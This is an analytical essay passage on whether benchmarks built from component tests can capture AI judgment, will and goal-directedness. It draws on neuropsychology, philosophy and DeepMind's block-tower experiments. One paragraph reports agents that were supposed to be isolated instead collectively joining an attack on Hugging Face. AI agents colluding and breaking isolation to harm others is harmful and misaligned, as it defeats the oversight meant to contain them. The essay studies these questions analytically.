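Critics of component tests need only the weak claim. If performance depends on how the parts are organised, a list of part scores leaves something out. A tester who also knew the organisation might be able to supply what is missing, as Dansereau did for mental arithmetic. Even the strong claim wouldn't rule out testing, because a property that nobody can deduce from the parts may still be easy to observe in the whole.

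### Patients who passed the tests

Some people with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain do well on tests of separate abilities but badly at organising ordinary life. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three such patients. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a variety of tests meant to detect frontal-lobe damage.

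Shallice and Burgess then gave the patients two tests in which they had to carry out several fairly simple tasks over 15 to 30 minutes and decide for themselves how to do so. One took place on a shopping street in London. The patients had to buy items such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, find out what they needed to know to send a postcard, and follow rules such as spending as little money as possible. In the other, they had to divide a limited time among six tasks. All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks.

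Shallice and Burgess ruled out explanations based on memory or motivation. They argued that the patients couldn't reactivate an intention after a delay when nothing in front of them signalled it. A patient might intend to move on to the next errand and still be busy with the first one when the time came. The system in the office move made a similar mistake, since Thursday's request for a schedule didn't mention the lift.

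In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, who had lost parts of both frontal lobes. His behaviour had changed profoundly and stayed that way for eight years. He couldn't meet his personal or professional responsibilities. Yet his measured intelligence was superior, and other neurological and psychological examinations found nothing wrong, so people took him for a malingerer. Brain scans showed damage confined to one region, and patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes didn't have the same problems with motivation and complex social behaviour.

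Later researchers found similar cases. The review *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes an architect with frontal damage who scored average or better on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire. Another patient scored normally even on several tests that psychologists consider sensitive to frontal damage.

Researchers wrote about these few patients because their scores and their lives didn't match, so the cases don't show how common the mismatch is. But they do refute the claim that anyone who scores well on a standard set of tests is competent. The cases are only an analogy for AI systems, because a language model has no frontal lobes and may fail in ways that no patient does.

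The errands test did measure the deficit, so the evidence counts against relying on component tests but does not support the idea that organising one's own behaviour is beyond testing. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, which adapts the task to a large shop, reports Shallice and Burgess's explanation that standard tests miss the problem because they rarely require people to plan and organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes, or to manage competing tasks. In standard tests, the examiner does much of the organising by saying what to do, when to start and when to move on.

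Defenders of separate tests can interpret the same cases differently. EVR's damage was in one place, which suggests he lost a particular component that the tests didn't cover. Reactivating an intention also sounds like a specific ability, and Burnell and colleagues already list something close to it under memory. But a good test of it would need a delay, other tasks to occupy the person, and no reminder, which would make it a lot like the errands test.

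### A museum with a room for everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, think it is hopeless to try to measure a general capability by adding tests for whatever the current ones leave out. They compare benchmarks meant to measure general capability to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that claims to contain everything in the world. The Muppet Grover walks through oddly chosen rooms, including one for carrots, until he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

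One of Raji and colleagues' two main cases is GLUE, a set of language tasks widely used to measure general language understanding. Its builders collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed these to eight or nine for practical reasons such as licensing, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. Raji and colleagues object that this selection doesn't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires. The other case is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. In a 2011 version, 45% of the photographs whose country researchers could identify came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

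They also quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff on averages. Classifying 80% of irises correctly might satisfy a botanist, but someone who wants to eat wild mushrooms needs a classifier that is right at least 99% of the time. An average over both tasks is hard to interpret because the same percentage means something different for each.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the lists of abilities by Hendrycks and Burnell. Raji and colleagues said a serious test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of cognition, and both lists do so. But every test is finite, which is as much a problem for tests of whole tasks as for tests of parts. A set of errands in London wouldn't show how someone would manage a hospital ward, so replacing component tests with whole tasks doesn't by itself produce a measure of general intelligence.

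Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, along with other methods for finding out how a system works. One is ablation testing, which they trace to a 1975 work by Newell. A researcher removes one component at a time and measures how well the system performs without it. This tests each component inside the working system, where interactions can affect the result. Suppose a system completes 80% of its jobs, but none if either its memory or its planner is removed. Removing either one lowers the score by 80 points. Because the two drops add up to 160 points, twice the whole system's score, they can't be treated as separate contributions to that score. They show that the system needs both components at once.

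Ablation is easier for some systems than for others. A developer can disconnect a search tool or a store of notes, but can't as easily remove "reasoning" from a language model without changing anything else.

### What emergence would look like inside a language model

Many AI researchers use "emergence" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, consider this a misuse of the word. For them, a property is emergent when a few high-level variables can describe and predict a system's behaviour without the underlying details. An engineer can predict a fluid's behaviour from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. Such a description may become possible without any abrupt change.

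Under this definition, test scores alone can't establish that an ability is emergent in a language model. A model might improve because it has formed a compact internal representation of a subject or because it has learned more special cases, and its answers might look the same either way. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings to tell which had happened.

OthelloGPT is a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had an internal representation of the board, though it had never been shown one. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of emergence, with two reservations. A later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, which is much less compact than a model of the board. There was also only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves.

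Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but combining many calculators would not produce a mathematician. They consider intelligence the ability to solve many different problems with a few easily adapted ideas. For example, physicists reuse the inverse square law, under which an effect weakens with the square of the distance, for gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers haven't yet shown that language models have this kind of intelligence.

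If they are right about what intelligence is, then a cognitive profile measures the wrong thing, however many abilities it includes. Two systems could earn the same ten scores, one by applying a few general ideas and the other by using many special-purpose tricks. But this objection depends on a definition of intelligence that many evaluators don't share. Hendrycks and colleagues ask how broad and skilled a system is, and a firm planning an office move may not care whether a good schedule came from general ideas or from tricks, unless the tricks would fail in an unfamiliar building.

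The same standard is a problem for people who say that will or judgment emerges from the whole system. Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. Krakauer and colleagues would also require a simpler high-level description of what goes on inside the system. An errands test might show that one AI system organises its work better than another, but it wouldn't provide that description.

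### How far a system comes apart

Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, gave probably the best defence of studying parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) argues that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the elements within each subsystem interact strongly while the subsystems interact only weakly with one another.

Simon's example is a building that is well insulated from the outside, with fairly good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm, though the rooms will still differ. After a few days the rooms will be equally warm too. Studying each room alone is enough to predict the first few hours. Predicting the next few days requires only each room's average temperature.

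In mathematical form, a simple system of this kind changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (A + \varepsilon C)\,x,$$

where $x$ describes the state of all the elements, $A$ contains the links within subsystems, $C$ contains the links between them, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. For times much shorter than $1/\varepsilon$, one can ignore $C$ with little error.

If abilities are like rooms, evaluators can test each one separately and learn most of what they need for short tasks. For long tasks they would have to account for how the abilities interact, but a summary of each ability might be enough, much as the average temperature is enough for each room. A cognitive profile could provide that summary. People who reply this way accept that the whole isn't an exact sum of its parts, but claim that the errors from treating it as one are small or easy to correct.

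The small errors can still build up over a long job. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that one ability fails to pass on something another needs, and that any such failure ruins the job. The chance of ruining the job is then about 10% over 10 steps and 87% over 200. A short test would make the abilities look almost independent, but a removal firm using the system for a month would find that they aren't. Simon's summary might make the prediction accurate, but only if the evaluator had measured how often these failures occur, and ten separate scores don't include that.

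It is also unclear whether language models are nearly decomposable. Simon expected complex systems to have this structure because they form more easily from stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches of a thousand pieces each, and whose unfinished work falls apart whenever they are interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each piece added, a watchmaker who builds the whole watch straight through will finish about 4 attempts in 100,000, while one who first makes units of ten pieces will finish about 90% of the units.

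Developers don't assemble a language model from finished abilities in this way. Krakauer and colleagues point out that, in systems that learn, the adaptive process changes every component individually. They also cite researchers at Anthropic who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in fairly simple contexts. Training might still produce fairly separate parts, but evaluators would need evidence that those parts match the abilities on their lists. The case for near-decomposability is stronger for a product that combines a language model with a separate memory store and search tool, since its developer can at least measure what passes between them.

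Separate AI agents should be easier still, because a developer can try to cut the links between them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a "patchwork" hypothesis that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that each lack it. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could have written alone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the hypothesis and warns of a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack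 on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows how much groups can matter, though it doesn't establish that a group had general intelligence. Testing one agent could have shown whether it tended to join when other agents invited it, but not that hundreds would do so together, because that also depended on what the other agents did and on whether the isolation held.

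## The case that will and judgment cannot be benchmarked

Before an office can move, someone has to decide that it should, and what would make the move a success. In a benchmark, the builder makes both decisions before the system starts work. Some critics conclude that benchmarks can't measure will or judgment. Their argument has four steps:

1. The builder of a benchmark fixes the task and the standard of success in advance.
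2. Having a will, in the strong sense, means choosing one's own ends, and having judgment includes deciding what the task is.
3. Once the builder has fixed the task and the standard, the system has no ends to choose and no task to identify.
4. The benchmark therefore removes what it was meant to measure.

The argument doesn't apply to will in the weaker sense of persistence, because a builder can supply a goal and see how long the system keeps pursuing it.

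In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett makes this kind of case against ARC, a series of visual puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 and that includes ARC-AGI-2. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted puzzles that a system's developer couldn't prepare it for, since evolution didn't prepare people for particular problems such as chess. Hackett replies that evolution didn't prepare people for a particular purpose either. Developers who enter ARC may not know the puzzles, but they know the goal is to solve puzzles, and they build their systems for that. For Hackett, an intelligent being has its own goals, and its actions succeed if they serve those goals, whatever an examiner thinks of them.

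Even if all four steps are right, they show only that benchmarks can't reveal a will, not that machines lack one or that people couldn't detect it in some other way. Critics often conflate these three claims, although each needs its own argument.

### Why judgment resists a rulebook

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant defined judgment as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. He argued that if people needed a second rule to apply the first, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. At some point a person must simply see that the rule fits. Kant concluded that people can practise judgment but can't learn it from instructions, and that a doctor or a judge may know many good rules and still misapply them.

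Suppose the firm tells its system never to book a van for a day when the lift is out of service. The landlord then writes that on the 18th the lift will carry passengers but no furniture. The firm can add a rule for such days, but the next message may raise a question that the new rule doesn't settle.

This means that no scoring key written in advance will cover every case, so scorers will need judgment. But it doesn't rule out judgment in machines. A neural network doesn't look up a rule for applying its rules, and neither does a brain. Developers train networks on examples, and Kant thought that examples sharpen people's judgment too.

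The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a related argument against early AI, which relied on explicit rules and facts. The scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith summarise it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which argues against the possibility of human-level AI. Dreyfus held that logically formulated thoughts are the end product of a tiny fraction of mental activity. He thought that beginners follow rules, while experts have practised enough to see what a situation requires. He also argued that a program storing a million facts has to find the few that are relevant now, and that a rule for finding them would raise Kant's problem again. People mostly avoid this search because their purposes and familiarity with a situation make some facts stand out.

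The memory test in the office move left out this problem because it named the fact to recall. A tester can restore the problem by surrounding the important fact with irrelevant ones, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young did with their email about an upgrade. Dreyfus's argument is also weaker against language models than against the programs he had in mind, because nobody writes out the rules a language model follows.

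Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone can study this kind of thinking in parts, because he thought any fact may bear on any belief. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception relies on modules that use only limited information, so two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. But deciding what to believe, he argued, can draw on anything a person knows. Whether to trust the landlord's date could depend on a strike in the news, a public holiday, or how often the landlord has been wrong before, and the weight of each depends on everything else one believes.

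Fodor's argument supports testing whole tasks instead of separate abilities, but it gives no reason to think that a benchmark of whole tasks must fail. It also isn't an argument against thinking machines, since Fodor believed that thinking was a kind of computation, though he doubted that existing theories of computation explained this part of thinking.

Brian Cantwell Smith requires more of judgment than these writers do. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls what AI systems do "reckoning" and contrasts it with judgment, which his employer, the University of Toronto, summarises as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". According to a review of the book in Philosophy Now, his explanation that computers don't "give a damn" about the results comes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

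On this definition, two managers might book the same van for the same day, but only one would be exercising judgment if only one cared whether the move went well. A benchmark that scores the booking can't distinguish them. A longer test might, since the manager who cares would probably check things nobody had asked about, but developers could train a system to make the same checks. In a passage that Landgrebe and Smith quote, Cantwell Smith says that neither deep learning nor any proposal made so far will lead to genuine intelligence. He could be right even if some future machine did have judgment.

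### Who does the difficult part

People often do much of the thinking before they give an AI system a problem. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He uses Herbert Simon's idea of a well-structured problem, which has a definite test for a solution, a set of possible states, and a set of allowed moves. Chess is well structured, but protecting Venice from flooding isn't, because people must first decide whether to build barriers, raise the city or reduce carbon emissions.

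Roitblat's clearest example is a set of puzzles by Mikhail Bongard. Each has two groups of six drawings, and the solver must name a feature that all the drawings in the first group share and none in the second has. In 2018 a programmer took a neural network already trained on a million images made from 24 basic shapes and trained it on an easier version of the puzzles. The network saw five drawings from each group and chose which of two further drawings belonged with the first group. Roitblat credits the programmer with most of the intelligence involved, because he had turned an open question into a choice between two answers.

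Roitblat makes a similar point about a study of medical diagnosis that compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could use the model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt the model used on its own, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. He thinks the prompt explains the difference between the groups.

He goes too far when he says that people make every important contribution and the machine only adjusts numbers. Those adjustments can produce structures that nobody designed, such as OthelloGPT's representation of the board. People also inherit most of their problems and methods from others, and a removal manager who learned the trade from a colleague can still have good judgment.

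His narrower claim is more convincing. If a person has already simplified a problem, a system's score on the simple version doesn't show that the system could have simplified it. This is true even if a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, since someone may have chosen the theorem and decided what would count as a proof.

Roitblat also argues, following the philosopher Ned Block, that we can never infer a system's method from its success. A system might solve ARC puzzles because human workers had labelled thousands of similar patterns. He says that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that a particular person took the cookies because the jar is empty.

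A correct answer can't prove which method a system used, but it can make one method more likely. Let $G$ mean that a system uses a general method and $T$ that it uses a trick, and suppose these are the only possibilities. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(T \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid T)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(T)}.$$

Suppose a tester is initially 10% confident that the system uses a general method, which would pass the test 90% of the time, rather than a trick. If the trick would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the tester's confidence only to about 11%. If the tester changes the puzzles so that the trick would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises it to about 67%. Roitblat calls for careful experiments to test whether a competence is general, so he doesn't seem to think the method must always stay hidden.

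### Tests that leave the task open

The third step of the fixed-goal argument fails because the system may not know what the builder has decided. A test-taker can have a lot to judge even when the standard is fixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had decided which email mattered, but the model had to work this out. The patients on the London shopping street knew their errands and the rules, but had to organise the work themselves.

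This answer works as long as the benchmark's builder can say beforehand what good judgment would be. It works less well when experienced people disagree about what the situation required, because the score may then only measure agreement with the builder.

Will is harder to test in this way. Hackett calls ARC's newest version, which uses games, "only a new costume for the same underlying logic", because the systems still pursue simulated goals. Even if nobody tells a system the aim of a game, it can only discover an aim that a designer chose. If the designer removes the aim, the system can choose freely, but the designer has no basis for scoring one choice above another.

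A benchmark builder could instead award a point to any system that took up a project nobody had given it. Developers who knew this would train their systems to take up projects, and it would be hard to say whose ends the projects served. Observers could still record what a system does when left alone and whether it keeps doing it, perhaps using measures of goal-directedness. This would give them evidence about the system's ends but no scale for ranking them.

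Hackett's views on IQ tests also weaken the fixed-goal argument. ARC resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles that psychologists use to test people. Those puzzles have fixed tasks and answers too, yet Hackett accepts them as indirect evidence of intelligence because the scores correlate with broader problem-solving ability. So a test can provide evidence about an ability without exercising all of it.

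To rule out the same kind of evidence for machines, the critic must also claim that developers will build systems to pass the test, which would break the correlation. This is plausible for a public contest with large prizes. The team that won first place in the 2024 ARC contest, with a score of 53.5%, trained a language model on large amounts of artificial data and then trained it further on variants of each test puzzle. A private test that an evaluator uses once would be much harder to exploit.

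### How people judge one another

Moving firms hire managers for their judgment, so they must have some way of assessing it. They can check how a candidate's earlier moves went, or ask an experienced mover to watch the candidate at work. The mover doesn't need a complete scoring key, and may realise only during the move that a fragile lamp was the main worry.

The fixed-goal argument doesn't rule out assessing a person or an AI system by examining the last fifty moves they organised, or by having experts review their decisions. Critics who claim that nobody can assess a machine's judgment at all need to explain why these methods work for people and not for machines.

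Both methods have weaknesses. A good record may reflect luck or easy jobs, and experts can be biased. Replacing the expert with another language model may add new biases. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites studies in which models used as judges favoured longer answers and were swayed by citations and formatting, whether or not the answers were right.

Roitblat trusts exams with fixed questions more when people take them than when language models do. When Alfred Binet designed tests for Paris schools in the early 20th century, he looked for indirect signs of intelligence, such as language skills. Later tests used vocabulary, which tends to correlate with intelligence among children who grow up speaking the same language. But a language model's designer determines its vocabulary, and its training text includes many similar tests and the material they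 draw on, so the same score may mean something different for a model.

This is a fair reason to distrust human exams as tests of machines. But experiments could partly settle whether, as Roitblat claims, such tests have "no validity for machines". Researchers could give many models a set of fixed judgment problems and check whether the scores predict how experts rate the models' decisions on long jobs.

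### The argument that no machine has a will

In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith say that AI will never develop a will because nobody can model the will mathematically, and a computer can only run mathematical models. They don't expect a will to evolve in a machine either, since engineers can't recreate the environment or the early humans from which human intelligence evolved. Their main argument doesn't involve benchmarks. They kept the core argument of their book in its second edition (2025).

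In their view, the will in an AI product belongs to people. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) reports their claim that every AI application rests on human intentions, even when its users want random outputs. In Thomson's *Where this is no will there is no way* (2023), the summary of an interview about the book identifies these people as the developers at companies such as OpenAI and the users of their products.

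The mathematical argument concerns complex systems, such as brains and the weather, whose parts and circumstances keep changing. Landgrebe and Smith say that these systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average growth factor over all players is

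$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05,$$

while the long-run growth factor for a single player is

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949.$$

If every player starts with 100 dollars, the average holding after 100 rounds is about 13,000 dollars, but the typical player has about 52 cents.

Machine learning relies on averages over past cases. During training, a computer adjusts a model $f$ to reduce its average error on $n$ examples,

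$$\text{average error} = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n},$$

where $x_1$ is the first input, $y_1$ is the right answer to it and $\ell$ measures the error. A low average is a good guide to new cases if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, so a low error in training, or a high score on a benchmark, guarantees nothing about the future.

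A non-ergodic process doesn't necessarily have a changing distribution. Suppose someone picks one of two differently biased coins at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run average depends on which coin was picked, but a model trained on many such series could do well on the next one. Even when conditions do change, a model may succeed without any guarantee that it will. A human manager's experience doesn't guarantee success with the next building either.

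In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) questions whether people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. Imperfect computer models are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. If using such models counts as coping, a machine that uses them can cope too, and if it doesn't, people can't cope either.

Jonathan Simon also distinguishes copying an individual from making another thing of the same type. Forecasters may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate hurricanes that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, someone who wants to live on as a computer program might need an exact copy of one brain, but a developer who wants human-level intelligence needs only a system of that general type, which might not be as complex as a brain.

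The same distinction applies to the will. Even if nobody can model a particular person's will, it doesn't follow that a machine can't have one of its own. To show that a machine can't, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify a feature of willing that no computation could have. A computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM asks what computation can't capture about wanting, and treats the question as unanswered.

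### Whether behaviour could ever show a will

Landgrebe and Smith make a separate argument that could support the claim that no behaviour would reveal a will in a machine. They compare a computer's supposed desires to the value of a dollar bill, which would be just a piece of paper if people didn't treat it as money. They say people impute awareness or desire to a machine much as they impute happiness to a cartoon clown, and that without observers only physical processes would remain. They apply the same idea to language in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), arguing that human readers supply the meaning of a model's output.

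If this is right, an AI system could refuse orders, pursue a project for years and defend it well without giving any evidence of a will. But people also have to judge one another from the outside. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can observe each other's consciousness only indirectly, and they only "presume" that their reader is conscious. They probably rely partly on the fact that other people are made like them. In that case, their objection to the machine is about how it is made, and they have to show separately that nothing made that way can have a will.

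The removal firm may not need to settle whether a system's will is real or only attributed to it, because a system that kept pursuing aims nobody had given it would cause the firm the same trouble either way.

### What a flawed benchmark can show

Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper distinguishes an absent ability from an unproven one. It discusses SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which leading models scored about 80%. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the problems had been in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark can't establish that models have the ability it tests, but that this doesn't show they lack it. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs,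 so the benchmark could understate models' ability as well as overstate it.

The same caution should apply to will and judgment. The fixed-goal argument and Roitblat's argument about simplified problems give good reasons to doubt that current benchmarks reveal will or judgment in the full sense, but no reason to think that machines lack them.

Landgrebe and Smith are less even-handed about future tests. They predict that constantly renewed tests, using data developers can't train on, will provide evidence that machines won't become intelligent. But they also doubt that anyone can design a test of reliable performance under changing conditions that developers won't learn to exploit. If every success might come from such exploitation, the results could only count against machine intelligence.

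Their definition of intelligence, taken from the philosopher Max Scheler, makes success even harder. An intelligent action must be sudden, new to whoever performs it and suited to that individual's goals, and it can't result from training or trial and error. A trained system could meet this standard only by doing something its training hadn't prepared it for. Much of the expert skill that Dreyfus admired would also fail, because experts acquire it through years of practice.

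## The case that will and judgment can be measured from behaviour

Psychologists sometimes measure motivation by giving people a task with shrinking rewards, letting them stop whenever they like, and recording how long they carry on. This test measures persistence, the weaker sense of will, which the fixed-goal argument doesn't cover. But it is hard to tell whether a system didn't try hard enough or couldn't have done better.

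### How fully a system uses its abilities

In April 2025 Tom Everitt, Rohin Shah and others at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses its capabilities towards the goal in its instructions, and calculate it as

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{predicted}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

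Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the system's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of random choices, and $R_{\text{predicted}}$ is what a system with the same capabilities would achieve if it used them fully.

Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average. Given how accurately a system can measure blocks, it should reach 17 cm, but it only reaches 16 cm. Its score is

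$$\frac{16 - 15}{17 - 15} = 0.5.$$

A second system, which measures less accurately, has a predicted height of 16 cm and reaches it, so it scores 1 even though its towers are no taller than the first system's.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks, in which a model types commands such as picking up a block or measuring it. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest two-block tower. Each measurement is slightly wrong, but the model can take as many as it likes.
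- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known heights into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible, and state the answer.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the two towers and build them. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts the work.
- **Combined task:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

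They also tested the component abilities separately. Models estimated the height of one block, listed possible arrangements, worked out how high an arrangement would be, selected the best one, and built towers to order. A simulation then turned the errors on these subtasks into a prediction for the whole task. For the cognitive effort task, it worked like this:

1. Look up how many arrangements the model listed when listing was its only job, and generate that many at random.
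2. Add an error to the height of each arrangement, drawn from the model's errors when it only had to work out heights.
3. Choose the arrangement that now looks best, then alter it by as many blocks as the model typically got wrong when selecting.
4. Record the height of the lower tower.

The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times for each task and setting. For the combined task, they also added the model's measuring errors at the start and its building errors at the end.

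They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of their predicted results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the two tasks that involved measuring could have been due to chance.

The models often measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it did not, and it built a worse tower than it could have.

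Goal-directedness also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as well during the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost flawlessly in isolation but did no better than the other models on the larger task.

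The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for some Gemini models, when the researchers instead counted measurements or checked whether a model rebuilt a collapsed tower. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting feature of each model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

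They also tried to change the models' motivation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its results on information gathering and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its results stayed well below what its measuring ability predicted.

### Objections to the measure

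An earlier interim report shows why Everitt and colleagues were careful to separate effort from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024) defined goal-directedness to include both the intention to reach a goal and competence at reaching it, so a model that improves at arithmetic counts as more goal-directed. In a simulated business, GPT-4o made more money than GPT-3.5 Turbo, partly because the weaker model kept exceeding its budget.

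GPT-4o did badly, however, when the most profitable choice went against the company's values. It may have been pursuing another goal, perhaps one from its training, and if we measure its behaviour only against the profit goal, this will look like weakness. The same problem affects the block tasks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

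*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because researchers have to attribute a goal to a system before they can detect goal-directedness in it. For example, a system that measures once and stops is half-hearted about building a tall tower, but it may be fully committed to finishing quickly. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover a system's goals, but it matters less to a firm that has set the goal and wants to know how well the system will pursue it.

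The forum post *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind) raises the more practical objection that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95%, so the tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. The measure also needs tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks and whose results can be calculated from the subtask results. An office move doesn't qualify, because nobody has a formula for calculating the quality of a move from scores for memory and planning. Everitt and colleagues hope that a system's score on tasks that divide cleanly will carry over to tasks that don't.

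### Weak motivation or poor integration

The main difficulty is that, under the formula, any unexplained shortfall between parts and whole (a composition gap) counts as a failure to use one's abilities fully, even though it could have other causes. For example, a system might take plenty of measurements but plan with only the first reading of each block. It would build the same 16 cm tower as a system that measured too little, and get the same score of 0.5, but the cause would be poor coordination between its abilities.

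Everitt and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that models get worse as a conversation grows longer. They took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation before asking for the tower. The models usually did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause. But this test doesn't distinguish weak motivation from poor integration, because an experimenter who announces each step compensates for both. The prompts keep the model working, and the experimenter organises the task for it, as examiners did for the patients with frontal lobe damage.

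A better experiment would change how much effort the task takes without changing how much coordination it needs, and then do the reverse. The two explanations would predict different results:

| Change to the task | If the system lacks motivation | If it coordinates its abilities poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Make readings less accurate, so that a good estimate takes ten instead of three | Score falls | Score stays about the same |
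| Make the system carry the heights through two more short calculations before it builds | Score stays about the same | Score falls |
| Give the system a table of its own readings before it plans | Score stays about the same | Score rises |

The researchers would have to calculate a new predicted result for each version and check that the system understands what the harder one requires. A system that doesn't realise it needs ten readings may stop at three, however motivated it is.

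The existing results fit weak motivation fairly well, since the models took fewer measurements, and measuring again takes effort but hardly any coordination. But the encouraging prompt closed only part of the gap. Perhaps one sentence of encouragement does little to motivate a language model, or perhaps motivation was only part of the problem.

The experiments left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, because these models often made up the simulated world's responses. Developers now let users set how much reasoning some models do, which varies effort more directly than encouragement does. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that more effort often raised overall success but could make a model fail tasks it had solved at a lower setting. These failures would be surprising if effort only determined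 how fully a system used fixed abilities, though some may be due to chance differences between runs.

Extra effort can also change what a system does. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents on a higher effort setting can devote less of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from what they already have and more to retrieving information, checking it and recovering from mistakes, though this varies a lot between tasks. The system in the office move failed to look things up and check them, so more effort may produce better coordination. The two explanations may therefore be harder to separate in practice than in the table.

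### What a system's internal map can explain

A system can also fail because it has misunderstood its situation. If the office system had recorded the lift's return as the 12th instead of the 20th, booking the van for the 18th would be a sensible way to pursue its goal. Someone who saw only the booking couldn't tell whether the system had the wrong date or didn't care about the lift.

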